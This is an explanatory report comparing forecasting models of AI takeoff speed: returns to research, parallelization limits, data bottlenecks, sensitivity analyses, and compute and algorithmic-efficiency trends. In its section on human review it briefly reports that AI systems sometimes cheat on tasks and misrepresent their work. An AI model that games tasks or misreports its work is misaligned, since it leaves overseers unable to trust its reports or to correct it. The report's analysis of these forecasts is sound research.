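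| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The estimates differ because the spreadsheet starts when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025, but training still takes 30 or 100 days. The 20% figure applies if companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If AI automates research suddenly, the longer delays are more realistic.

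Both calculations let training get shorter without limit. If there is a limit, because some computations have to wait for earlier ones, Ord's argument applies and the acceleration eventually ends. The delay may also be smaller than calculated, because the 20% calculation treats research and training as separate steps, although companies do both at once, and because some improvements don't require a new training run. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far that can go.

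### How many researchers can work at once?

Automating research would greatly increase the number of researchers, but they are useful only if there is enough separate work for them. In Jones's equation, λ reduces the benefit of extra researchers but sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers the lack of a limit implausible. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because the engineers have to build and test one improvement before they can start on the next.

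He adds a new input, parallelization technology, which covers the tools that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Effective research input is then the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available and the amount the tools can put to use. For example, if a company runs a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until the tools get better. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

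- If the tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models are right.
- If the tools improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but it takes longer.
- If the tools improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Because of this, a return to research (r) above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Nobody knows which of the three cases applies. Copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents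 stop helping.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with the point that a growing population of AI researchers may do the most easily divided work first, in which case later additions would help less than earlier ones. The paper calculates, holding λ constant, that a decade of fast growth in AI research effort would produce more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress. The figure would be lower if λ fell as the number of researchers grew.

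### Algorithms could accelerate without the economy

Most of the models assume that better AI research leads to better AI for everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithmic progress can accelerate even if AI gets no better at most jobs.

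Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months to double, then 9, then just under 7, and these doublings make AI 10%, 5% and 2.5% better at ordinary work. Broad capabilities then improve at about 10% a year, then 7%, then 4%, slowing down even as algorithmic progress speeds up. This could happen if good data is plentiful for AI research but scarce for other jobs.

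Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They admit that their division is too sharp, since a narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and software, where computers can check answers easily. A narrow system might also discover a way to learn from far less data, and its progress would then spread to other work.

This omission mainly affects the economic forecasts. Davidson's model and GATE both convert effective compute into automated tasks across the economy, so faster algorithms always bring forward the automation of other work. If faster algorithms do less to automate other work, output will grow more slowly than the models predict, even if the forecast for AI research is right. METR's time horizon has a similar problem. Ord points out that an AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable only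 on the kinds of task METR tests, and could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

### Running out of useful data

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of data, since part of software progress is getting the same capability from less data. For this reason, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the amount of data is unlikely to be a serious limit once AI does the research. It identifies two other problems as greater concerns.

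AI learns today's research methods from millions of human explanations and examples, which won't exist for methods it has just invented. It may therefore match human researchers on old methods but fall behind them on the new ones. Data quality is also harder to improve beyond the level of the best human experts, because companies can no longer buy better examples from people. AI would have to produce the examples itself, which takes time and compute.

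Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. It argues that they slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. For example, if successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each step is still 25% shorter than the one before. The acceleration would disappear if the slowdown factor instead grew by a third with each step, from 1.5 to 2 to about 2.7, because every step would then take 18 months. Forethought gives reasons to expect the factor to stay constant, but no measurements.

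A shortage of data could also delay takeoff before AI can do all the research. In five of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers named data as a constraint on building systems that contribute meaningfully to research. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. They note that AI can create and check its own training material in mathematics and coding, while biology may depend on slower real-world feedback.

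AI would need still more data to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although companies may refuse to share their data and employees may resist being replaced.

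### Human review, politics and competition

As long as people have to check AI's work, their time limits the speed of research. One participant in the interview study expected this limit to disappear once models can evaluate their own answers. But Chan and colleagues report that AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so dropping human review would be risky.

Replacing human reviewers with AI doesn't remove the need for experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats testing ideas by experiment as the main bottleneck and derives an upper limit on how much greater intelligence can speed up progress.

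Governments and voters could delay or stop takeoff even if it were technically possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They argue that if AI progress still needs more compute, even small obstacles to releasing models would matter, because they reduce the revenue that pays for compute. The effect of regulation depends on when it starts and which activities it covers, so a single percentage for the delay would have little meaning.

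Competition could slow AI progress or speed it up. Rival companies duplicate research and divide the available chips, which slows progress. But Burtsev finds that if companies share improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even when no single company's research would do so on its own.

### Omissions that make takeoff too slow

Software-only models leave out the feedback loop in which AI helps produce better chips, which in turn speed up AI progress. Chan and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, because new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Hardware automation would therefore do little to shorten a software explosion that lasted months. It matters more if software progress can't keep accelerating by itself, because hardware automation could restart the acceleration later.

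A quicker feedback loop runs through company budgets. As AI improves, its developer earns or raises more money and buys more chips, even if AI has little effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening already. This loop speeds up takeoff for as long as investors can supply enough money and factories can supply enough chips.

AI systems that do research may also have advantages that aren't reflected in a simple headcount. Trammell notes that their research taste could improve much faster than a person's, and that they presumably wouldn't leave to start rival companies. Developers might eventually make them more varied than a human team, although copies of today's models tend to share the same biases.

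The effect of research that needs less compute is harder to judge. Forethought considers a case in which algorithms would have improved only half as fast if training runs had stayed the same size. This would halve r, taking the estimate for language models from 1.9 to 0.95, just below the level needed for acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories, which have fewer chips, already do some work on algorithms that suit small training runs. If AI researchers found enough such algorithms, software progress could keep accelerating on the chips that companies already have.

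## How long do the models put between AGI and superintelligence?

Forecasts of the last part of takeoff start at different events. Davidson's 2023 estimate starts when AI could readily do all cognitive tasks, which is where his three-year takeoff ends. AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model start earlier, when AI can do all the coding at a leading company. A 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden starts when AI does all AI research. It estimates how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year and has no fixed endpoint.

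| Forecast | Starts when AI can do | Ends at | Central estimate | Spread | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2023) | All cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year | – | Growing |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (AI 2027) | All coding, far faster than people | Superintelligence | 13 months | 80% range: 3 months to over 70 years | Fixed |
| Davidson and Houlden | All AI research | No end point | 57% chance of at least 3 years' progress in one | 18% chance of at least 10 years' | Fixed |
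| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | All coding | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 | Growing |
| Lifland's own forecast | All coding | Superintelligence | 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Growing |

The second, fourth and fifth rows are roughly comparable. All three end with AI that beats the best professional at virtually every cognitive task, by twice the margin by which the best professional beats the median one. Their starting points are close, although AI 2027's superhuman coder is a harder target than the Automated Coder. Davidson's 2023 estimate covers a shorter stretch, so it should be lower even at the same pace of progress. The third row needs converting before it can be compared with the others.

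### Three inputs and a ceiling

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* begins with an AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the company gets no more chips, and only its software improves.

The first input is how much faster software improves as soon as the company deploys this AI. A simple formula gives a factor of 15. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because experiments still need chips. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they also duplicate one another's work. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ran from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

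The second input is r, the return to research. The estimate starts at 1.4, a figure for computer vision, and doubles because better algorithms also make AI more capable. Improvements made after a model's initial training raise it to about 4. It then falls to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments has stopped growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for algorithms suited to ever larger machines. A last deduction, for ideas used up by 2030, leaves 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Even the smallest of these five adjustments changes r by a quarter, which would be enough to take 1.2 below the threshold of 1. The median of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that progress would accelerate at all.

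The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI of this kind takes 10^28 FLOP, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. AI would therefore need to improve by about four orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as people do. They guess that learning could become a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient, partly because a brain sees very little data for its size and spends little of its time on relevant material. They use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the first gain, which brings the total to 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

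This is the most speculative of the three. The individual guesses added up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, and Davidson and Houlden cut that to 10 in case they had double counted. One of them acknowledged in the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation assumes, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

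### A run with the median inputs

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling takes the length of the previous one multiplied by:

2^(p·(1/r − 1))

Here p, which measures how strongly extra AI labour affects the pace of research, is 0.3. After every doubling, r falls by the same amount, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by the number of AI researchers it is worth, has recently doubled every three months. With research eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. They also assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a year of overall progress corresponds to two years of software progress, or eight doublings. With the limit 11 years of overall progress away, 88 doublings are left, and each one lowers r by 1.2/88, or about 0.014.

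The second doubling takes 2^(0.3·(1/1.2 − 1)) ≈ 0.966 times as long as the first, or about 11 days. Repeating this calculation for each later doubling gives the rest of the run.

| Progress made, at the recent pace | Time elapsed | r | Length of the next doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 1 year | 2.7 months | 1.09 | 9 days |
| 2 years | 5 months | 0.98 | 9 days |
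| 3 years | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 10 days |
| 4 years | 10 months | 0.76 | 14 days |
| 5 years | 15 months | 0.65 | 27 days |
| 6 years | 26 months | 0.55 | 79 days |
| 7 years | 6 years | 0.44 | 14 months |

Progress speeds up by only about a third, then starts slowing after five months, when r drops below 1. The first twelve months still bring about 4.4 years' worth of progress, mostly because research was eight times as fast from the start. After six years, the limit is still four years' worth of progress away, but software improves more slowly than it does today, and in this run only more chips would speed it up again.

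The same calculation with r starting at 0.6 gives 1.5 years of progress in the first year. With r starting at 2.4, ten years of progress take about six months.

Davidson and Houlden drew all four inputs at random many times. At least three years of progress fitted into one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years did in 18%. The same progress fitted into four months in 41% and 12% of the runs, respectively. Allowing for retraining time barely changed the results. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but that version also starts with a higher r and more distant limits. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a limit some 30 orders of magnitude away or a fundamentally new kind of AI.

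About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. If AI already matched top human researchers, another improvement that large would probably take it well beyond them in many fields. Whether that counted as superintelligence would depend on the definition.

### From months to a stall

AI 2027's forecast also keeps the number of chips fixed. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario. Their 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

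The upper end of that range is so distant because a slow run gets no new chips to speed it up. The last step is from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field, and the 80% range for how long human researchers would need to complete it extends to a million years. Even if AI did the work 2,000 times as fast, that would take 500 years. At the median of 95 years, the simulation completes the same step in about two months, with AI speeding up throughout.

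The AI Futures Model makes both extremes less likely because the company keeps buying chips. A run can still reach superintelligence within months of automating research, or slow down until the company has more chips, depending mainly on how quickly research taste improves.

The date when the Automated Coder arrives matters for the same reason. With one group of settings, the model's takeoff lasts 2.7 years. If the Automated Coder doesn't arrive until about 2040, takeoff lasts more than four years, probably because the supply of chips is growing more slowly by then.

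With Lifland's inputs, the version released in December 2025 gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years. In his own forecast, he raised these to 30% and 60% based on his judgement about factors outside the model. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which he thought could matter within a year or so. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He expected the model's unknown errors to make takeoff slower, but he gave that less weight.

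In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview published in August but recorded earlier, Lifland put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at ten years or a little more. He also explained why these durations don't match the gaps between his median dates. His median was then 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

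Both can be true when slow outcomes are much slower than the median. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 years away, and the next step is equally likely to take 0.5, 1.25 or 6 years. The median wait for the coder is 6 years, and the median of the nine possible totals is 9 years. The difference is 3 years, although the median length of the second step is only 1.25 years. Subtracting one median date from another can therefore make takeoff look much slower than the forecaster expects. The same effect explains why the medians for AI 2027's three stages add up to nine months, while its median for all three together is thirteen months.

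### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Changing the starting milestone changes the results considerably. The AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder. With the same inputs, it gives a 38% chance that takeoff measured from the superhuman coder, a later milestone, is at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about 13 months. Nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of milestone, since the time limits are only about a month apart.

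Definitions also explain most of the apparent gap between Lifland's estimate and Davidson's 2023 estimate. Lifland's two years include the time from the Automated Coder to AGI, for which his median is 1.25 years. Medians don't subtract exactly, but this leaves roughly a year from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson estimated that this step would probably take less than a year. His estimate was a judgement about what happens after his modelled takeoff ends, so their agreement is not strong support for either estimate.

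The gap between AI 2027's forecast and Davidson and Houlden's mostly reflects a real disagreement. Both keep the number of chips fixed, and they start from similar AI. AI 2027's superhuman coder is better at coding than Davidson and Houlden's starting AI and perhaps a little worse at choosing experiments. To compare speeds, Davidson and Houlden convert AI 2027's milestones into years of ordinary progress. They treat the superintelligent AI researcher as roughly a 100-million-fold improvement in rank over their starting AI, where moving from 1,000th best to 100th best would be a tenfold improvement. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this is equivalent to a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress. Davidson and Houlden allow another four years for the step to superintelligence.

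AI 2027's median forecast is ten years of progress in 13 months, about nine times the recent pace. The median run calculated above progresses at 4.4 times the recent pace over its first year and never comes close to ten years of progress on fixed chips. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median, compared with 50%, by definition, in AI 2027's own forecast. The difference comes mainly from the return to research. AI 2027 used values of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points, while Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a median of 1.2 that falls as software improves.

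The conversion is rough, especially the four years for the last step. If that step were worth only one year, AI 2027 would be forecasting seven years of progress in 13 months, and the two forecasts would be closer. The AI Futures Model's 38% lies between the other two figures, but it assumes a growing chip supply. With a fixed supply, it would be lower and closer to Davidson and Houlden's 20%.

These forecasts are not independent. Lifland worked on AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model and reviewed Davidson and Houlden's paper, which used AI 2027's speed-up estimates as part of its evidence. The forecasts' agreement that takeoff could plausibly take about a year is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among separate groups would be.

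## Which inputs make the modelled takeoff fast or slow?

AI 2027 differs from Davidson and Houlden mainly because it uses a different value for one input, the return to research. Modellers look for such influential inputs through sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs and seeing how the result responds. Each of the three common methods can mislead.

### Three tests on a small example

If the length of takeoff is the effective compute gap divided by the speed at which AI developers cross it, the central guesses of four orders of magnitude for the gap and half an order of magnitude a year for the speed give a takeoff of eight years. The gap could be from two to six orders of magnitude, and the speed from a quarter to one order of magnitude a year.

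The simplest test changes one input and keeps the other at its central value. Changing only the gap gives a takeoff of 4 to 12 years, and changing only the speed gives 4 to 16 years. Changing both together gives a wider range than this test shows, from 2 years for a small gap crossed quickly to 24 years for a large gap crossed slowly.

A Monte Carlo simulation draws all inputs at random, so it does include such combinations. If each input is equally likely to be at its lowest or highest value, takeoff lasts 2, 6, 8 or 24 years with equal probability. These durations don't show which input matters more, and they are equally likely only if the inputs are independent. If a small gap always came with a high speed, takeoff would last either 2 or 24 years.

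The third method divides the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, among the inputs. Here the mean is 10 years and the variance is 70. Learning the speed would remove 51% of the variance on average, and learning the gap would remove 36%. The other 13% comes from the interaction between them. Tadepalli's finding that efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion is this kind of result. One weakness of the method is that extreme outcomes dominate the variance. The 24-year case alone contributes 70% of it, so an input can score highly because it affects very long takeoffs, even if learning it would reveal little about whether takeoff could last less than a year.

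All three methods depend on the ranges the modeller picks and use the same equations throughout. If the speed rises during takeoff, every number in this example is wrong, and none of the tests would reveal the error.

### What matters in the Full Takeoff Model

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation on Davidson's model and also tested its inputs one at a time, an analysis it describes as "superficial". In that test, it moved each input from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up. Davidson (2023) used these runs to rank the seven inputs that most affect how long takeoff lasts in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

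| Rank | Input | What makes takeoff faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Compute required to train AGI | A low requirement, which leaves more room to raise the share of the world's chips used in one training run |
| 2 | Effective compute gap | A small gap |
| 3 | Penalty for doing research in parallel | A small penalty, so that extra AI researchers add more |
| 4 | Returns to software research | High returns |
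| 5 | How much easier research is to automate than other work | A large difference, so that AI already speeds up research when takeoff begins |
| 6 | Bottleneck from research tasks AI can't yet do | A weak bottleneck |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | A large effect, so that a smaller training run is enough for full automation |

The ranking depends partly on how wide a range each input is given. The training requirement is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, which is partly why it ranks first. The bottleneck ranks only sixth, but it can still change a run considerably. With Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for the exponent ρ in the CES formula, automating 75% of research tasks speeds up research at most 64-fold. With ρ at −1, the limit is 16-fold.

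The *Takeoff speeds report* also changes the inputs together. The table shows the length of takeoff in its medium scenario.

| Input values | With AI's help | Without AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

AI's help makes takeoff 2.8 times as fast with the best-guess values but only 1.7 times as fast with the conservative ones. The size of this speedup therefore depends on the other inputs, and a test that changes one input at a time can't measure that dependence.

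The middle 98% of the Monte Carlo runs cover almost the same range as the table, from 0.3 to 28 years. Davidson linked the inputs, which makes them more likely to all come out fast or all slow. This would rarely happen if Epoch had drawn them independently. Fast growth of spending in one area of AI usually comes with fast growth in others, and a high training requirement tends to come with a wide gap and slower growth in spending. He thinks he made these links too strong, which makes extreme takeoffs too common, but no input could fall outside its chosen range, which has the opposite effect.

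### Why the start can move without changing the length

The length of takeoff is the time between its start and end dates, so an input that moves both dates equally doesn't affect it. Suppose every task needs 100 times as much training compute as expected. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff starts four years later. The ratio between the compute needed to end takeoff and the compute needed to start it is unchanged, so takeoff lasts just as long unless effective compute is growing at a different rate by then.

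In Davidson's model, the training requirement affects the length of takeoff only because later training runs already use a larger share of the world's chips. It affects the date of full automation much more. When Epoch lowered the median requirement by five orders of magnitude, the median date moved almost ten years earlier, from early 2043 to late 2033, while the median takeoff shortened by just over a year.

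Daniel Kokotajlo's settings show the same pattern. He lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 3×10^29 FLOP, raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, and narrowed the gap from four orders of magnitude to two. In his run, AI could automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and a singularity followed in mid-2028. With Davidson's central values, full automation comes in 2044, so Kokotajlo's changes brought it forward by about 16 years. Takeoff, measured on research tasks, shortened from 5.5 years to between 2 and 4.5 years.

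If cumulative research spending grows by 25% a year, raising software returns to 2.5 makes software efficiency double every 1.1 years instead of every 2.2. Effective compute then grows by about 0.64 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 6.3 years instead of eight, not counting any help from AI. Kokotajlo thought the higher value fitted the evidence better. Davidson had deliberately assumed slower progress than most measurements showed, and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

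Different inputs also matter at different times. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's contribution to software and hardware progress becomes significant relative to rising human investment when AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. Its contribution to growth in spending on chips becomes significant at about 45%. Takeoff starts at 20%, so human investment largely determines when it starts, and the inputs that govern automated research have most of their effect afterwards.

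A wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive sooner, if nothing else changes. Work that is hard to automate may also be hard to do without, which would strengthen the bottleneck in research. One critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, set ρ for research to −1.25 and removed the option of replacing training with longer thinking. Together, these changes slowed takeoff and delayed AGI.

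Part of the gap's effect comes from a shortcut in the equations. The model always sets the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20%, in orders of magnitude, at half the gap from 20% to 100%. With an AGI requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and about 1% at 10^30. Raising the requirement to 10^39 and the gap to seven leaves the 20% mark at 10^32 but lowers the 1% mark to about 3×10^28. Making the hardest tasks harder therefore cuts the compute needed for the easiest ones by a factor of about thirty, and the surge in investment comes about two and a half years earlier for no reason to do with the easy tasks themselves.

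Davidson would have guessed that the lower gap was at least as wide as the upper one, but with some settings this would have implied that the AI of the time could already do far more than 1% of tasks. When the same critic rewrote the code so that the upper gap no longer affected the early tasks, takeoff with the changed settings lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Drawing more random inputs would not have exposed the assumption that the upper gap affects the early tasks.

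### What moves growth and timing in GATE

GATE's exponent ρ controls how strongly unfinished tasks hold back the rest. The *GATE* paper uses −0.65, and users can choose any value from −5 to −0.2. Under the ceiling formula for the task model, these values limit the gain in total labour input as follows.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Limit with 50% of tasks automated | Limit with 90% automated |
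| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.17 | 2.3 times | 16 times |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 5.8 times | 350 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

The limits differ enormously, but Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still accelerated greatly even with much stricter bottlenecks than the default. This is partly because automation raises the limits in the table. Even with ρ at −5, automating half of all tasks in five years raises the limit by 18% a year, and full automation removes it whatever ρ is. How quickly AI takes over tasks therefore matters more to growth in GATE than how well tasks substitute for one another.

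Adjustment costs, the extra cost of building quickly, mainly affect timing. Potlogea and Ho don't report a run that isolates them, but the formula gives an idea of their size. Suppose ordinary capital follows the same formula as chips, with an exponent of 2, and the economy invests an amount equal to its whole capital stock in one year. The stock grows by 83% at GATE's lowest setting for these costs, 73% at the default and 62% at the highest. That is a delay, but it doesn't prevent takeoff. (The GATE paper describes the default as losing around 70% of such an investment, so it may have confused the share lost with the share kept.)

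Early investment also depends on expectations, and falls if investors doubt that AI can automate most tasks. Preferences could matter just as much, though engineers rarely discuss them. In a growth model like GATE, a household invests more only if the return exceeds its discount rate plus η times the growth rate of its consumption, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 20% a year, the default settings require a return of 34%. At the top of GATE's range for η, the required return is 125%, which would rule out many more investments.

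GATE also shows why some inputs should not be changed alone. Its return to hardware research is the ratio of two inputs. The defaults give about 1.8, but the ratio can range from 0.06 to 100 if a user sets each input anywhere in its permitted range. Differences between runs may also come from numerical errors, because each run searches for the best values of about 800 choices, five for each of 160 years.

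### What separates fast runs from stalled ones

The AI Futures Model has a sharper threshold than GATE, at the point where research taste improves as fast as new ideas get harder to find. The table applies the model's formula for successive doublings of the AI R&D progress multiplier, assuming that the first doubling takes six months and that better taste is the only source of further speed-up.

| Rate at which taste improves | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
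| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland's median | 121% | 13 years |
| 27% higher | 100% | 5 years |
| 59% higher | 87% | 2.9 years |
| 2.5 times as high | 71% | 1.7 years |

A 27% error in a rate that researchers have only begun to measure is enough to remove the slowdown. Chip supply growth largely determines how long takeoff lasts in slow runs, but in the fastest runs takeoff ends before many new chips arrive. A test that varied chip growth in only one of these cases would therefore overstate or understate its importance.

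Other inputs mostly affect when takeoff starts. The Automated Coder's arrival can shift by years depending on the time horizon it needs and whether the trend in horizons accelerates. These inputs affect the later stages mainly because the arrival date changes the conditions at that point, such as how fast the chip supply is growing.

### The inputs that recur

Nobody has run the same test on all of these models, and their milestones and ranges differ too much to compare scores directly. The order below is therefore a judgement about how much each driver affects the length of takeoff.

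| Driver | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return to software research | Fourth in Davidson's ranking | Matters less, because software can't race ahead of the economy | Separates fast runs from stalled ones |
| Distance between milestones | Second in the ranking | Sets how quickly tasks become automatable | Sets how much improvement is left after coding |
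| Work or equipment that AI can't replace | Sixth in the ranking | Weaker effect than its builders expected | Limits the gain from automated coding |
| Growth in chips | Affects the date most | Drives both automation and growth | Matters most in slow runs |

The return to software research ranks first because it can decide whether progress speeds up or slows down, and it is central to the models that hold the number of chips fixed. A longer distance between milestones mostly makes the same process take longer. The chip supply ranks last only because it has little time to grow during a fast takeoff. It would rank much higher for arrival dates.

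Some inputs matter in only one model. Household preferences affect investment only in GATE, because the other models don't derive spending from them. In Davidson's model, takeoff can be very short if there is still room to enlarge training runs. Research taste is a separate input only in the AI Futures Model.

### Do the results just restate the modellers' opinions?

For most inputs, Davidson put half the probability between his conservative value and his best guess, and the other half between his best guess and his aggressive value. The median of each of these inputs was therefore his best guess before Epoch excluded any draws. Wider ranges would have produced a wider spread of takeoff times. One could object that 10,000 runs merely turn one person's opinions into precise-looking percentages.

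The AI Futures Model's developers accept that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses. They argue that any forecast of AI relies on such guesses, and that a model makes them explicit so that other people can change them. By changing the settings of Cotra's earlier model, for example, Kokotajlo found that the training requirement accounted for most of the difference between his dates and hers.

The results can also surprise the people who chose the inputs. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast later because the AI Futures Model's results conflicted with his intuition. Davidson's median takeoff was shorter than the takeoff in his best-guess run, partly because Epoch had excluded implausible inputs. Potlogea and Ho left GATE's optional bottlenecks off by default to avoid steering its results.

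These replies justify using the models to find where people disagree, but they don't make the percentages more reliable. A surprising result may come from a faulty equation, as it did with the easy tasks in Davidson's model. Better measurements would help most, but the two inputs at the top of Davidson's ranking still rest largely on analogies with brains and on guesses about language models. Researchers have estimated the returns to software research and the penalty for parallel work from historical data, but their results differ severalfold.

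## How well do the models fit what has happened since 2023?

The returns to research are hard to measure, but the models also use growth rates for training compute, algorithmic efficiency and AI's abilities, and several years of data now exist for these. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown faster than in Davidson's 2023 settings, but progress has so far been slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

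### Training compute

The training compute of notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Davidson's settings imply about 2.7-fold yearly growth for the largest run, with spending roughly doubling and a dollar buying about 26% more computing power each year. Extending the 2010–2024 trend to 2026 is guesswork. Cunningham and colleagues call data on newer models scarce, and in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho writes that AI had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth".

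Chip supply is easier to track. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold under Davidson's settings. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. But more chips don't necessarily mean bigger training runs, since companies also need them for experiments and serving customers.

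### Algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Modellers often use the one from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by two thirds each year, which is threefold progress. This covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5-fold progress a year for all stages together. In 2026 Ho raised his own best guess to tenfold a year, though he says it could easily change.

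The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. The lowest comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular improvements.

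| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All training | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho (2026) | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16- to 60-fold | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining | 1.5-fold for small runs, 2.5-fold for the largest | – |

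The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho's tenfold figure includes the later training that teaches models to reason step by step, but there is too little public data on that training to fit a trend. MIRI's figure includes gains from distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't improve the best AI, so the rate at which smaller models catch up is too high to use in a model of progress at the frontier.

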